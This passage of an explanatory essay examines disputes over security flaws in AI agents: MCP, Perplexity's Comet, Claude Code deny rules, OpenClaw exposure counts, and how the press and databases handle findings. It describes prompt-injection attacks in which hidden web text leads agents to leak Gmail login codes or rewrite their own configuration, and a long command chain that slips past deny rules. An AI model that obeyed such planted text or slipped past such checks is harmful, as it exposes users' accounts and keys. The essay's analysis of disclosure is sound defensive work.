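Some of OX's proposals would do this better than others. One was that the kits should block risky programs by default. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already allowed only a few named programs, but OX got past this by giving one of those programs an option that made it run something else. OX presents this as proof that individual products can't protect themselves. But a list in the kits could be bypassed the same way if it allowed the same programs, which many legitimate servers need.

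OX also suggested a switch that developers would have to turn on before the kit would run arbitrary commands. But the kit receives only the command, with no information about whether Ben or a stranger wrote it, so every developer would have to turn on the switch to start any local server. Most would copy the line that turns it on from an example without thinking.

The most promising proposal was to start only servers that somebody has fully described in advance. Visitors to the web form at Ana's employer could then choose from a list but not write a command. This would stop the stranger, but Ana would also need an administrator's approval to add a server that wasn't on the list. For personal computers, Hirschberg suggests copying direnv, a tool that asks for approval again whenever its configuration file changes.

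OX could strengthen its case by publishing how many products it examined. If 30 of 40 products that let users add local servers had made this mistake, the kits would probably be a large part of the cause, but if it was 30 of 3,000, the developers would look more to blame. Somebody could also rebuild the vulnerable products with a changed kit, then count how many attacks fail and how many ordinary set-ups stop working. On the evidence so far, the products had real flaws, and the kits are easier to misuse than they need to be.

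MCP has had a major revision since the dispute, but it probably didn't change how local programs start. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists changes that include removing sessions and the opening exchange between agent and server, but none of its headings concerns how local programs start. An individual kit could still add a check without a change to the standard.

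Anthropic also no longer formally owns the standard. In December 2025, a month before OX wrote to it, Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's policy refers to a list of intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. So the people who maintain the kits also decide which complaints about them are valid, and a finder who disagrees can do little except publish.

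### SquareX and Perplexity

Unlike OX and Anthropic, SquareX and Perplexity disagreed about what the software did. In November 2025 SquareX, a browser security company, published *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, about Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Ordinary browsers keep websites and extensions from running programs on the computer. SquareX reported that a built-in Comet extension could start programs through MCP, and that users could not see the extension in the list of extensions or switch it off.

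Only pages on Perplexity's own site could communicate with the extension, so an attacker would have had to take over one of those pages, interfere with the connection or replace an extension. SquareX demonstrated the last method by switching on the browser's developer mode, installing a fake extension by hand and using it to run ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Perplexity called this "fake security research", according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. Perplexity objected that a person had done the hard part of the attack in SquareX's video. SecurityBuzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* reports that Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another browser security company, also thought the attack had to clear "a significant bar". SquareX replied that it used the fake extension only to show,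 without breaking into Perplexity, what the MCP connection could do.

The two companies also disagreed about whether the attack required the user's permission. Perplexity said that users had to consent when they set up a local MCP server and again when it ran a command. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports SquareX's reply that its researchers had not set up any server, saw no request for permission, and knew of outsiders who had repeated the attack. Both accounts could be true if Comet asked for consent in its settings but the extension could bypass those settings. An independent test of the old version would settle the disagreement.

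SquareX and Perplexity also disagreed about the private report. SquareX said it reported the flaw on 4 November and had heard nothing when it published on 19 November. Perplexity said it could not open the report and that SquareX ignored its requests for access. The coverage includes neither company's emails. Either way, fifteen days was a short wait, particularly if Perplexity had not yet read the report.

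After SquareX published, Perplexity disabled the MCP connection in an unannounced update. It later confirmed this and said it had acted out of an "abundance of caution". A company may close an unlikely route because of publicity, so the update doesn't prove that Comet's users had been in danger. But Perplexity explained that the "hidden API" was how Comet ran local MCP servers, so the capability was real and "fake" was the wrong word. SquareX showed what an attacker could do after getting in, without establishing that a stranger could do so.

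### Dividing the responsibility

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* proposes a way to settle such arguments in advance. Its author, who works for a company that reports flaws in AI products, complains that vendors almost always reply, in effect, that the problem isn't theirs. Cloud computing faced a similar problem when businesses began renting computers from providers such as Amazon. The industry made the provider responsible for securing the buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer responsible for securing its own data, accounts and settings.

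The proposal applies this to three kinds of AI product. For a chatbot, the vendor would secure the service, and the customer would control who uses it and what they type. For an AI browser or coding assistant, the vendor would provide a sandbox and sensible permissions, and the customer would vet any add-ons. For agents that an organisation builds itself, the organisation would be responsible for their design and the data they handle, while the model's maker would remain responsible for the model. Across the three, model makers, product makers, deploying organisations and users share the responsibility.

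OX's attack on Windsurf is a useful test because all four had a part in it. Suppose Ana's employer lets its programmers use Windsurf, and one of them copies a prompt from a hostile website. Windsurf then reads hidden instructions on the site and adds an entry that starts the attacker's program to its own MCP configuration.

| Party | Its part in the attack | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its model obeyed text from a web page | Train the model to resist, without any guarantee |
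| Product maker | Its product let the agent change the configuration unasked | Show the user the new command and ask first |
| Deploying organisation | It allowed Windsurf on work computers | Confine Windsurf to a sandbox, or ban it |
| User | The programmer copied the prompt | Avoid unknown prompts, though the hidden text was invisible |
| MCP's maintainers | They designed the entry that starts a program | Make the feature harder to misuse |

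Under the proposal, Windsurf's maker should have made its agent ask the user first, which is sensible. Anthropic's argument leads to the same conclusion, since it relied on the user being able to refuse the change. But the proposal has no role for MCP's maintainers. A cloud provider's contract with each customer can set out who does what, whereas Ana's employer has no contract with the people who maintain a free standard, and may not even know that Windsurf uses it.

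It also doesn't cover what happens when one party fails to do its share. An OX researcher told Muncaster that Windsurf's security team had not replied and that the flaw was still unpatched in May, nearly three weeks after OX published. At that point only Ana's employer could protect its programmers, by confining Windsurf or banning it, and before April the employer had no way of knowing that it needed to.

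Asking for permission would help, but it could also let the vendor shift blame to the user. If Windsurf told the programmer only that it wanted to update a settings file, most people would click "approve". The vendor could then say that the user had consented, even though the user did not know the update would start a program. It would be fair to hold the vendor responsible for showing what the change would do, and the user responsible only for a choice they could understand.

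## Do finders have reasons to exaggerate?

OX Security and SquareX each found a real problem but described it in stronger terms than their evidence supported. Both companies sell security products. Most finders gain from attention, and frightening findings get more of it.

### What publicity is worth

Security firms mainly gain customers from publishing their findings. OpenAI's security programme recently paid an average bounty of about $590 per report. If a firm charges $50,000 for a year of testing, one new customer brings in about as much as 85 bounties, so a widely read blog post can easily be worth more than a bounty.

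Publicity can also attract investors. In March 2026, VentureBeat published an article about OpenClaw's exposure to the internet. AllMind's *OpenClaw has 500,000 instances and no enterprise kill switch* summarised the article for investors and predicted more demand for products from Cisco, Palo Alto, CrowdStrike and Cato Networks. Cato had supplied the number in the article's headline.

Individuals gain conference places and job offers from their findings. Suppose Ben is finishing his studies and wants to give a talk about the hidden sentence. The title "Web pages can add calendar entries" would be accurate, but a busy selection committee may be more likely to notice "CalendarJack: how one sentence hijacks your life". Academics want citations, and a large number in the introduction makes a paper's subject look important.

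A company that reports a flaw in a rival's product benefits because the finding makes the rival look careless and the company look careful. Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave, which makes a web browser, helped write a report on Perplexity's rival browser, Comet. Sahib's page, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, lists ten articles and blog posts that followed from Brave's work on such browsers, and says that OpenAI adopted several of its recommendations.

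Some of these motives are visible in how finders present their work. Oasis Security named its OpenClaw flaw ClawJacked, and Adversa AI named two later findings TrustFall and SymJack. Adversa's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) recommends the company's own tool, SecureClaw, alongside its warnings. The tool is free, so it works as an advertisement. OX offered a paid product alongside its estimate of 200,000 vulnerable installations.

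Timing can help too. Cato's number came out during RSAC, a large security conference. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cisco's chief product officer said there that OpenClaw-style power without governance was "unmanaged risk". At the same event, Cisco presented its own product for securing OpenClaw.

Other companies then comment on the finding. In CPO Magazine's *Security Research Finds OpenClaw AI Agent “Trivially Vulnerable” to Hijacking*, the head of SailPoint, which sells identity security, calls ClawJacked a "wake-up call" about identity security. When several vendors agree that customers need more security products, their agreement is weak evidence of how serious one flaw is. They may well be right, though, since firms tend to sell products for problems they know about.

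Finders also have reasons not to exaggerate. Vendors and conference committees remember finders who wasted their time, and a firm that wants to sell to AI companies has a reason to treat them fairly. These reasons probably restrain established researchers more than a new company that badly needs publicity.

### Half a million OpenClaw installations

*ASTELD* reports that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations faced the internet, more than 30,000 had material security risks and more than 15,000 were directly exploitable. Three companies produced these numbers at different times, though the wording makes each sound like part of the one before. The 30,000 also does not measure what the paper says it does.

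*ASTELD* cites the security-rating company SecurityScorecard and a VentureBeat article that put the three numbers in one table. The 500,000 figure comes from Etay Maor of Cato Networks, who searched Censys, a search engine for connected devices, during an interview on 24 March.

The 30,000 comes from Bitsight, another security-rating company, which observed more than 30,000 installations exposed to the internet between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. CPO Magazine and McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, describe the number the same way. VentureBeat changed the label to "exposed instances with security risks" in its table, and *ASTELD* called the risks "material". The 30,000 and the later 500,000 therefore both count exposed installations.

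The last number comes from SecurityScorecard, which found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* reports that about 15,200 of them would let an attacker run commands remotely.

The table also includes three other counts. Adversa's OpenClaw guide gives the January count from Censys, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) gives the count from the security company Hunt.io, and Cato Networks (2026) gives Shodan's.

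| Date in 2026 | Installations | What the number counts | Who counted |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Reachable from the internet | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Reachable | Bitsight |
| 3 February | over 17,500 | Reachable and, according to Hunt.io, vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253 | Hunt.io |
| February | 40,214 | Reachable | SecurityScorecard |
| February | about 15,200 | Reachable and open to remote commands | SecurityScorecard |
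| 25 February | over 45,000 | Reachable | Shodan, cited by Cato |
| 24 March | almost 500,000 | Reachable | Maor, using Censys |

The number of reachable installations seems to have grown elevenfold in the last four weeks. According to *ASTELD*, OpenClaw's GitHub stars rose by only half over the same period, from 224,000 to 335,000. Stars are a poor measure of use, and OpenClaw was spreading quickly in China in March, so much of the growth may be real. But Shodan and Censys scan the internet differently, and a broad search can pick up duplicates and decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The 500,000 is best treated as a rough upper figure until someone publishes a repeatable search.

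The 15,200 vulnerable installations that SecurityScorecard counted are about 3% of 500,000, but about 38% of the 40,214 installations the count came from. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026) gives a similar number out of 135,000 installations, or 11%. None of these percentages measures the share that was vulnerable in March, because by then many owners had probably installed the January fix and finders had published new flaws.

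An installation is reachable if a stranger can connect to it, vulnerable if it has a known flaw, exploitable if an attacker could use that flaw under the owner's settings, and attacked only if somebody has tried. The numbers usually shrink at each step. According to Adversa AI, O'Reilly's search in January found hundreds of reachable control pages, but only eight were completely open. Conscia reports that another researcher, Maor Dayan, found 42,665 reachable installations and verified that 5,194, about 12%, were vulnerable. That is a minimum, since Dayan may not have been able to confirm every vulnerable one.

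A scan is also a poor way to measure the danger from CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that ClawSpiral links to the 15,000. The attack goes through the owner's browser, so it also works on a laptop that no scan can detect. The attacker still has to get the owner to open a malicious page, even if a scan has found the server. So the count includes people who were in little danger and misses others who were in more.

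There is much less evidence of actual attacks. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but a breach at the same address doesn't show that anyone attacked OpenClaw. In February, Cato found a criminal offering access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000, including the private conversations and passwords held by the executive's OpenClaw assistant. This is a more direct sign of harm, although the criminal, as the seller, also had reasons to exaggerate.

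Headlines often skip these steps. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* turned SecurityScorecard's 28,663 addresses into systems over which OpenClaw agents "give hackers full control".

### Adversa and the deny rules

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Two days later, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) reported a flaw in the agent's deny rules, which let users list commands it must never run.

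Programmers can join several commands into one line. Claude Code normally splits the line and checks each part against the rules. Adversa found that when a line had more than 50 parts, Claude Code stopped checking them and asked the user whether to proceed.

Adversa tested this with a forbidden command that contacts a website. Claude Code blocked the command when it was alone. When the command came at the end of a long chain of harmless ones, Claude Code displayed a message that there were too many parts to check individually and asked for permission. It would have run the command if the user had clicked "yes".

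This is a real flaw, because people write deny rules so that a careless click can't override them. Anthropic seems to accept the principle, since its *Changelog* (2026), which lists the changes in each version of Claude Code, records fixes on 9 and 10 April for two other cases where a deny rule had become a permission request.

Adversa then described how a criminal could use the flaw to steal passwords. The criminal publishes a software project with a long list of build instructions, one of which sends the user's secret keys to a stranger. A programmer asks Claude Code to build the project, and Claude Code combines the instructions into one line and gets permission to run it. Adversa's published tests cover only the permission step. They don't show a model assembling such a line from a hostile project, or any keys leaving a computer.

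The model might well have refused. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* quotes Adversa as saying that Claude caught "some obviously malicious payloads" during testing. Adversa left this out of its web page. It argued that a better-disguised payload could get past the model, which is plausible, but it did not report testing this.

Adversa also warned that automated systems may approve such requests without a person checking them, which would make the flaw much more serious. This is plausible, since Anthropic fixed a bug on 9 April that let joined commands skip some required prompts in automatic modes. But Adversa didn't demonstrate this either.

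The title and heading of Adversa's report claim more than its tests support. They call the flaw "critical", but a table in the report rates it "high". They also say that Claude Code bypassed the rules "silently", although it told the user that it couldn't check the command. "Silently" is easier to defend if it means only that the message didn't mention the deny rule.

In its title, Adversa blames the flaw on the cost of tokens, the units of text that a model processes and users pay for. It also predicts that AI companies will cut more security checks to save money. But by Adversa's own account, Anthropic limited the checks because they were freezing the screen. Adversa also recommends checking the deny rules first because this is "cheap string matching", which ordinary code can do without using tokens. AI companies may one day skip security checks to save money, but this bug is poor evidence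 that they will.

Adversa gives no source for its claim that the flaw affected "500K+ developers". Even if that many people used Claude Code, the flaw mattered only to those who had written deny rules. For an attack to work, they also had to open a hostile project and, in normal use, approve the command. Cyber Security News' *Critical Claude Code Flaw Silently Bypasses Developer-Configured Security Rules* still reported that the flaw was exposing "hundreds of thousands of developers" to theft.

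Anthropic's response is harder to establish. On 4 April, Adversa AI added that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90, under the description "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". In Anthropic's changelog, that phrase appears in a line about PowerShell, a command tool used mainly on Windows, but the flaw was in the code for Bash, a different command tool. Anthropic had released version 2.1.90 on 1 April, the day before Adversa published.

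None of the entries up to 18 April mentions the limit of 50. Anthropic may have fixed the flaw without saying so, or in a later version. Classmethod (2026) lists changes to Bash permission checks in a July release, but it is unclear whether they cover this flaw. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* had already reported that Anthropic had shipped a fix. Adversa had a motive to exaggerate the danger, but its most consequential mistake may have made people feel safer than they were.

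### Brave and Comet

Brave was building its own browsing agent when it examined Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, introduces Brave's assistant, Leo, near the start and mentions Brave's nearly 100 million users at the end. Its evidence is still much more complete than Adversa's.

They put hidden instructions in a comment on Reddit and asked Comet to summarise the page. Without further input from the user, Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code and posted both the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have taken over the user's Perplexity account.

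The demonstration supports one of Brave's broader conclusions, that an agent can get around the browser protections that normally stop one website from reading another. Comet carried a secret from Gmail to Reddit because it could use both. Brave also warned about banks, company systems and stored files, which an agent could plausibly reach in the same way. But Brave didn't test these, and a bank might require confirmation on the customer's phone.

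Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, and Brave told the company the next day that the fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

Perplexity accepted Brave's report, though it later dismissed SquareX's as fake. Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed", and that the company had worked directly with Brave, according to PPC Land. Both companies could be right if Perplexity had blocked the demonstrated attack but not other versions of it, though most readers would probably take "fixed" to mean more than that.

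The best independent support for Brave comes from Trail of Bits, a firm that Perplexity hired to test Comet before its launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt-injection techniques that could get private information out of a user's Gmail. A firm that works for the vendor has more reason to play down a flaw than a competitor does, so Trail of Bits' agreement with Brave is stronger evidence than a second competitor's would be.

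The audit also shows that Perplexity knew about this kind of danger before Brave wrote to it. But Trail of Bits did not publish its account until February 2026, and the MIT AI Agent Index, which records what companies disclose about their agents, listed no outside testing of Comet. For about six months, the public learned about this weakness from a competitor and from others who examined Comet without being hired to.

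Brave's interest matters more in its recommendations. It proposes keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and promises to describe its own approach in a later post. Willison (2025), who doesn't sell a browser, concluded from Brave's reports that the whole category of agentic browsers deserves deep scepticism. Willison also complained that Brave's October post about two more flaws didn't make clear whether the vendors had fixed them.

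### Names and press attention

A memorable name can be useful even if the finder chose it for publicity. Until ClawJacked got its CVE number, for example, the name was the easiest way for security teams to search for the flaw and discuss it.

Names can also cause confusion. *ASTELD* uses the name ClawJacked for CVE-2026-25253, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.1.29. But Oasis gave that name to CVE-2026-32025, which OpenClaw fixed almost a month later in version 2026.2.25. Someone who relied on the paper could have installed a version from early February, believing they were safe from ClawJacked. A finder can reduce this risk by listing the name, CVE number and fixed version together as soon as all three exist.

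Publicity can also make a vendor act. Cursor was silent for months about a bug Mindgard had reported, then said it fixed the bug the day before Mindgard published. Perplexity switched off Comet's connection to local programs after SquareX published its findings. In both cases, a finder who sought less publicity might have waited longer for the vendor to act.

Commercial finders can write a dramatic title and still do careful work. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project run commands and steal keys. They work for Check Point, a large security company. Their title includes two CVE numbers, which readers can look up, and they worked with Anthropic before publishing.

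A flaw with a famous name might attract attackers as well as defenders, but the name's effect is difficult to measure. Finders tend to name the flaws they consider most serious, and attackers would probably favour those anyway. A fair test would compare the number of attacks on named and unnamed flaws that are equally severe, widespread and easy to exploit. The exposure counts for OpenClaw can't be used for this comparison because they show how many installations attackers could reach, not which flaws they used.

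### Checking a frightening report

Suppose Ana sees the headline "Critical flaw exposes two million users of AI assistants". She can check most of what matters without understanding the code. She can start with what the finder made the assistant do, preferably as shown in a recording or in a test that someone else has repeated. If the recording shows a false calendar entry and the text warns of emptied bank accounts, the theft is a prediction that the recording doesn't demonstrate.

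She should then look for everything the victim has to do. A flaw that needs only an incoming email is more urgent than one that requires the victim to install a strange program, switch off a protection and approve a command. Advisories often show this better than headlines do. According to an Anthropic advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026), one attack worked only if the user ran the ZSH command shell and the attacker could get Claude Code to read untrusted text.

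The same advisory says that people with automatic updates already had the fix, so most readers could stop reading there. If a report doesn't name the affected versions, Ana can't tell whether it concerns her. She may have to ask the vendor, or avoid the risky feature until she gets an answer.

The figure of two million needs a date, a method and a clear unit, since it could refer to downloads, accounts, internet addresses or people. A finder who searched for installations should publish the search. If the report gives only "up to" two million, Ana can disregard the number and still take the flaw seriously.

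Finally, a reader should read the vendor's reply directly. A claim that a flaw is fixed should include a version number and a description that matches the flaw. A reader who had looked up version 2.1.90 in Anthropic's changelog would have seen the word "PowerShell" and known that the question was still open.

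## Who passes the findings on, and where are they recorded?

The public will rarely see the page where a finder first describes a flaw. People are more likely to hear about it several steps later, from a news site or a chatbot. In 2026, for example, Adversa examined 11 open-source agents and found that attackers could get past the command filters of ten. The news site Security Affairs covered the finding, and SC Media condensed that coverage into a brief that takes about a minute to read, *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

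### From the finder's page to the general reader

Finders often send journalists a press release or brief them under embargo so that articles appear the same day as the findings. Advance notice gives reporters time to ask the vendor for comment, and it lets the finder choose who hears first and which result to emphasize.

The security trade press can add facts that the finder omitted. SecurityWeek quoted Adversa's admission that Claude had caught some malicious payloads, which Adversa's own page about deny rules left out. SC Media's short brief has less detail. It explains that the filters fail because they inspect a command before Bash, the program that runs it, rewrites it. It also names Continue, the only agent that blocked every attack. But it doesn't name the other ten or give their vendors' replies, so a programmer who uses a different agent has to go back to Adversa. SC Media belongs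 to CyberRisk Alliance, which also runs events and awards for the security industry.

Reporters also ask outsiders for comment. When the browser security company LayerX found a way to make Claude's Chrome extension send files to an outside server, CyberScoop quoted Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who called the flaw "a useful demonstration" that monitoring an agent's prompts is not enough. Sharma knows the subject well, since Manifold has found a flaw in the same extension. But Manifold is also a security company, and his comment doesn't show that anyone outside LayerX tested the flaw.

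Specialist writers tend to cover fewer findings and link to the original. The weekly newsletter tl;dr sec, which sells advertising space to security companies, summarises research for people who work in the field. Willison (2026) also assesses the research. In October, Parameter Labs reported that an attacker could steal a ChatGPT user's private data by getting the user to open a shared link. Willison explained each step of the attack and called OpenAI's $5,000 reward "a bit cheap".

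A specialist can also question a vendor's figures. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which software instead of the user decides which actions to allow, the default in most Claude Code plans. It announced that in a test it had commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts had succeeded against its newest models in this mode. Willison passed on the figure, asked for more independent confirmation, and described a malicious software package that auto mode might not recognise. Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode and reported that it worked 80% of the time.

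A reader on the forum Lobsters then explained how both figures could be right. In Rehberger's attack, Claude unpacked a file from the malicious website and ran some code without detecting that this would also run the attacker's code. This was not a prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the site. The 720 attempts had tested a different kind of attack. Willison added a dated correction to the original post, but copies made before then don't include it.

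Taxpayer-funded national alert centres turn findings into advice for organisations in their own country. ThaiCERT did this with BeyondTrust's finding about Codex. A centre may summarise a company's post without repeating the company's test, so an official warning does not necessarily confirm the finding.

General newspapers reach far more people, and companies find them harder to ignore. In September 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three real companies during a security test in May. Google had known about the break-ins since July and had decided they did not warrant an announcement. According to Willison, it disclosed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* got in touch.

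Whether an outlet charges readers affects which version of a story they read. The Information, which sells subscriptions, was first to report a similar break-in by a Meta model, but Willison linked to CNN's later version because it was free. Readers who followed the link got an account one step further from the original reporting. The Information also published *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot*. Anyone can read and repeat the title, which names the four products, but only subscribers can read the details users need to decide what to do.

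Aggregators repeat findings that others have already published. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) retells an article from the news site The Decoder about research by Zenity. Zenity had found that a prompt injection against one public agent on Amazon's platform for business agents could compromise the other agents in the same account and region, because the platform's default permissions were too broad. ClawBeat adds that this has "significant implications for the OpenClaw ecosystem", although Amazon's platform is a separate product. The implications it lists, such as better sandboxing and narrower permissions, would apply to almost any agent flaw. ClawBeat names no author, so a reader can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the analysis.

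A late retelling can still be useful, for example to someone choosing a browser. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* draws on Infosecurity Magazine's report of another LayerX finding, in which a web page got six AI browsers to hand over passwords by presenting the task as a game. PointGuard AI lists the vendors' responses near the top. OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and three smaller vendors did not reply. But LayerX's page, the magazine's report and PointGuard AI's summary all describe the same set of tests, so the two retellings do not independently confirm the finding.

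### Four attacks in ten days

The Next Web reported in a headline on 20 July 2026 that four teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, all through the same flaw. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) combined research on Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connections to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions into one story about what happens when people give agents access to their email.

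Constantin starts with a flaw that Manifold found in Claude for Chrome. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. A hostile extension already installed in the user's browser could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking.

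A story like this helps readers who would ignore four separate bug reports. It also suits The Next Web, which has a general technology audience and sells conference tickets and coworking space. But the writer chooses which findings to include, and readers don't see the ones left out because they didn't fit.

Chance alone could easily produce four findings in ten days, without any surge. Suppose research teams independently publish 40 findings of this kind a year, or slightly more than one every ten days on average. The chance of four or more in any particular ten days is about 2.5%, but a year contains 36 such periods, so the chance that at least one of them has four or more is about 60%. If teams publish 100 a year, the chance for each period rises to nearly 30%. Rehberger alone published 29 posts in August 2025.

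Publication dates also cluster because of conferences and disclosure deadlines. Black Hat takes place in early August, so finders have a reason to announce results in the weeks before it. Two 90-day deadlines that start in the same week also end in the same week. Showing that something had changed in July would require counting findings by a fixed rule over a year or more, using the dates when teams discovered the flaws. The cluster would have a plausible cause if, for instance, many teams had found flaws in a feature that vendors had all introduced in June.

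Whether the flaw is the same one, as the headline also claims, depends on how broadly one defines a flaw. One test is whether a single repair would stop all four attacks. Anthropic could stop Manifold's attack by having the extension check that a click is real. The flaw there is a missing check in ordinary code, much like the account-number bug in Ana's calendar. Adding that check would not stop memory poisoning of the kind that fooled the ElizaOS bot, so at least two of the four attacks need different repairs.

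Constantin is right in a looser sense. These agents can read private data, and they act on commands without verifying who gave them. Giving an agent access to fewer accounts would limit the damage from both a fake click and a false memory. That is good advice, but it follows from how people build agents in general and doesn't depend on the month's findings.

The story then returned to the security industry when Adversa AI, which finds flaws and sells security testing, recommended the article in its digest and condensed the four findings into a one-sentence list. A reader of both could mistake the digest for further evidence of the trend, but it only points to the same article.

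### The Cloud Security Alliance's rapid notes

Some retellings look more like research than news. The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry association that publishes guidance on cloud and AI security. Its *CSA Research* describes this work as "vendor-neutral and consensus driven". Volunteer experts write the guidance in more than 20 working groups, each on its own subject. Reaching agreement this way is slow, which is a drawback when companies want advice within days of a flaw becoming public.

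The association also publishes notes that it labels as AI-assisted rapid research. With this label, it discloses that it used AI and worked quickly, but not who checked the text or whether a working group agreed with it. A note written within days must also rely mostly on what the finder and the press have already published, unless somebody at the association repeats the attack.

The format can make such a note seem more authoritative than the articles it draws on. A security manager who would hesitate to show the board a blog post may be willing to cite a document with numbered references and the association's name on it. If those references all lead back to one company's test, that test is still the only evidence. The notes would be easier to trust if each named a human reviewer and marked which statements the reviewer had checked against the finder's own page.

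The association already uses a suitable standard in related work. Its CSAI Foundation is organising "AI-assisted but human-verified" additions to vulnerability records, according to SecurityBrief UK. The association is also a CVE numbering authority, but its initial scope covers only its own software tools, so that status gives it no special say over flaws in other companies' agents.

### What the lasting records keep

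News articles soon become hard to locate, so people use databases to look up old findings or count how many there have been. Five databases cover agent flaws in some form.

| Record | What qualifies | Who checks an entry | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | A vulnerability in a product | A numbering authority, often the vendor | Weaknesses with no clear fix, and misbehaviour without an attacker |
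| GitHub advisories | A vulnerability in a software project, usually open-source | The project's maintainers, and GitHub's reviewers for some entries | Closed products and online services |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack on an AI system, by researchers or criminals | MITRE's staff | Accidents that involve no attacker |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm that has appeared in the news | The database's editors | Anything the press ignored |
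| OECD incident monitor | An incident or hazard in the news | Software writes the summary and classification | Anything the press ignored, and often details of the harm |

The CVE list and GitHub's advisories are the most useful to someone who has to install a fix, because they list the affected versions. But they are falling behind. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, said in August 2026 that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now took three or four weeks. Willison reports that Craig-Wood therefore has to release fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the number.

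MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of case studies and methods that attackers use against AI systems. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published four case studies of OpenClaw, all based on researchers' reports. They cover the exposed control pages, the one-click attack, a malicious skill and a web page that could plant lasting instructions in the agent. MITRE gives a CVE number for only the one-click attack, so the catalogue records findings that a search of the CVE list could miss.

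MITRE calls the four attacks "critical incidents", although researchers carried out all of them. A separate label shows whether researchers have only demonstrated a technique or real attackers have used it, which MITRE calls "realized". The label describes the technique, not the product. For example, MITRE marks the theft of data through an agent's tools as realized and lists OpenClaw's weaknesses beside it. This means that attackers have stolen data that way, but not necessarily from an OpenClaw user.

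The study of the malicious skill also shows that software's popularity can be misleading. The researchers exploited a weakness in the skills marketplace and got the skill more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look trustworthy.

The AI Incident Database collects events that the news media have already covered, so its contents depend on what journalists chose to report. If no journalist writes about Ana's umbrella, the database will have no entry for it, while a similar trick on a famous product might get one within days. Anyone can suggest an incident, even anonymously, but entries are still based on published reports.

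The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also draws on news reports but relies more on software. Its *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* covers two criminal campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. The criminals hid instructions on websites to make agents send them money. A model wrote the summary, which mentions "financial losses", and classified the case as an incident on the grounds that the harm was "realized, not just potential".

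Neither text names a victim or an amount. Zscaler's discovery of the campaigns shows that criminals were trying to steal money this way, but not that anyone lost money. If nobody did, the case would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The OECD marks both texts as AI-generated and asks people not to report them as its official views. A journalist who writes that the OECD has confirmed the losses would be ignoring that request and presenting an AI-generated interpretation of a news article as an OECD finding.

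Both news-based databases are also poor measures of whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because their totals rise when editors become more interested in AI as well as when more people suffer harm. When a newspaper cites a rising total as proof of growing danger, that total partly reflects the press's own coverage.

### FLARE-AI and the single report

Suppose Ben's hidden sentence works on assistants from two companies. Today he would have to fill out a different form for each company, and perhaps two more for CERT/CC and a database. FLARE-AI, the common reporting form that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2026, would let him write one report and send it to all of them.

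FLARE-AI grew out of a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-house evaluation is not enough*, which argued that AI companies need outsiders to find what their own testers miss. The paper called for a standard flaw report, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared way to get reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI provides the report and a way to deliver it, but each company still decides whether to offer legal protection.

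On the form, the person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the report stops there and the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence can itself be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the report concerns a vulnerability, a hazard, a security incident or some other real-world incident, and which further questions appear.

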